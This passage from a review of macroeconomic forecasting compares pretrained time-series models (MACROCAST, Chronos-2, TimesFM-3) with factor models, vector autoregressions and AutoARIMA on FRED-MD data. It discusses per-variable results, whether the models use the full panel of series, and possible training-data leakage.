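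The gains vanish at twelve months partly because of the choice of target. Carriero and colleagues forecast growth in a single month a year ahead, whereas Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, who found large gains at long horizons, forecast average growth over the whole period. Suppose that a tenth of the variance of monthly growth comes from a component that stays the same all year and the rest is independent noise. Knowing that component perfectly lowers the RMSFE by 5% for a single month, but by about 35% for the twelve-month average. A ratio of 0.995 for a single month therefore doesn't contradict the earlier results.

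Results also differ widely between variables, which the medians don't show. The pretrained models avoided the factor model's very large errors for the federal funds rate, and MACROCAST cut the error for payrolls by 25% one month ahead. But for industrial production at that horizon, the two models that explicitly use the panel were best, with ratios of 0.962 for the vector autoregression and 0.967 for the factor model, against 0.987 for MACROCAST and 1.011 for Chronos-2. For unemployment, the vector autoregression and Chronos-2 both had ratios of about 0.81, against 0.958 for MACROCAST.

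Chronos-2 was far ahead for housing. Its median ratio improved from 0.884 at one month to 0.762 at twelve, compared with 0.959 and 0.921 for MACROCAST. Carriero and colleagues suggest that some of this lead may come from the larger model's broader training data. The benefit could come from training on similar series or from leakage, and this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether these models used the panel

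Only the factor model and the vector autoregression take the whole panel of 123 series as input, so they are the only two models in the table that can safely be compared on how they use it.

The MACROCAST paper does not explicitly state whether the model uses other series when forecasting one. Some details suggest that it does. The training slices contain 32 to 126 variables, and Carriero and colleagues shuffle the columns so that the model cannot rely on a variable's position, a precaution that makes most sense if the variables enter together. The model also forecasts all the series in one pass, although software can process many separate series that way too. However, the first stage of training used only single series.

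Similarly, Carriero and colleagues say that they used the released Chronos-2 model as it was, but not whether they grouped the series. They also describe it as turning values into a fixed vocabulary of symbols, which is how the original Chronos works. The original could not use related series.

They report no version of either model restricted to each target's own past, so the pretrained models' lead over the autoregression can't be credited to the panel. Even if MACROCAST forecasts each series alone, the panel still influences it through the second stage of training, because some of the models that generate its practice data use every series. In that case the model would learn from the panel how economic series typically behave, but wouldn't get this month's news about the economy from it.

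Carriero and colleagues also cite a 2026 working paper by Guerron-Quintana and co-authors that varied the number of FRED-MD variables. Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian vector autoregression on average, most clearly in crises. Tuning Chronos-2 on the short macroeconomic sample made its forecasts worse for most variables and horizons, which Guerron-Quintana and co-authors attribute to overfitting. MACROCAST may have avoided this because simulation provided far more training data, but its paper does not report how the model would have performed without the second stage.

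### Forecasts of months after the training data ended

Another way to avoid contamination is to test a model on months after its training data end. Ebrahim and colleagues did this with TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter model that Google released on 31 August 2026. Its documented training data end in November 2023. They took the 101 FRED-MD series without gaps and used the previous 240 months of untransformed levels to forecast January 2025 to June 2026.

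Their error measure is the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a forecast's average absolute error by that of a naive forecast over the series' past. AutoARIMA had the lowest average score, 0.540. The pretrained model TiRex and a simple average of three classical methods both had 0.556, and TimesFM-3 had 0.607.

AutoARIMA did not clearly win, since the differences were not statistically significant and the medians were close, at 0.411 and 0.426. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average. In one case, it projected that the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates would continue far beyond what happened. AutoARIMA still ranked first for the months from November 2025 on, at 0.722 against 0.857. However, all the forecasts started from the same date, so the 101 series cover a single episode, and a different starting date could have changed the ranking.

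The same paper found that pretrained models did better when histories were very short. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, with every method limited to the last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had an error of 1.046, compared with 1.096 for the best classical method and 1.175 for AutoARIMA. With full histories, the leading methods were within 2% of one another. US macroeconomic series have decades of data, so the full-history comparison applies to them.

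TimesFM-3 can also take related series as inputs, but Ebrahim and colleagues gave it only each series' own past.
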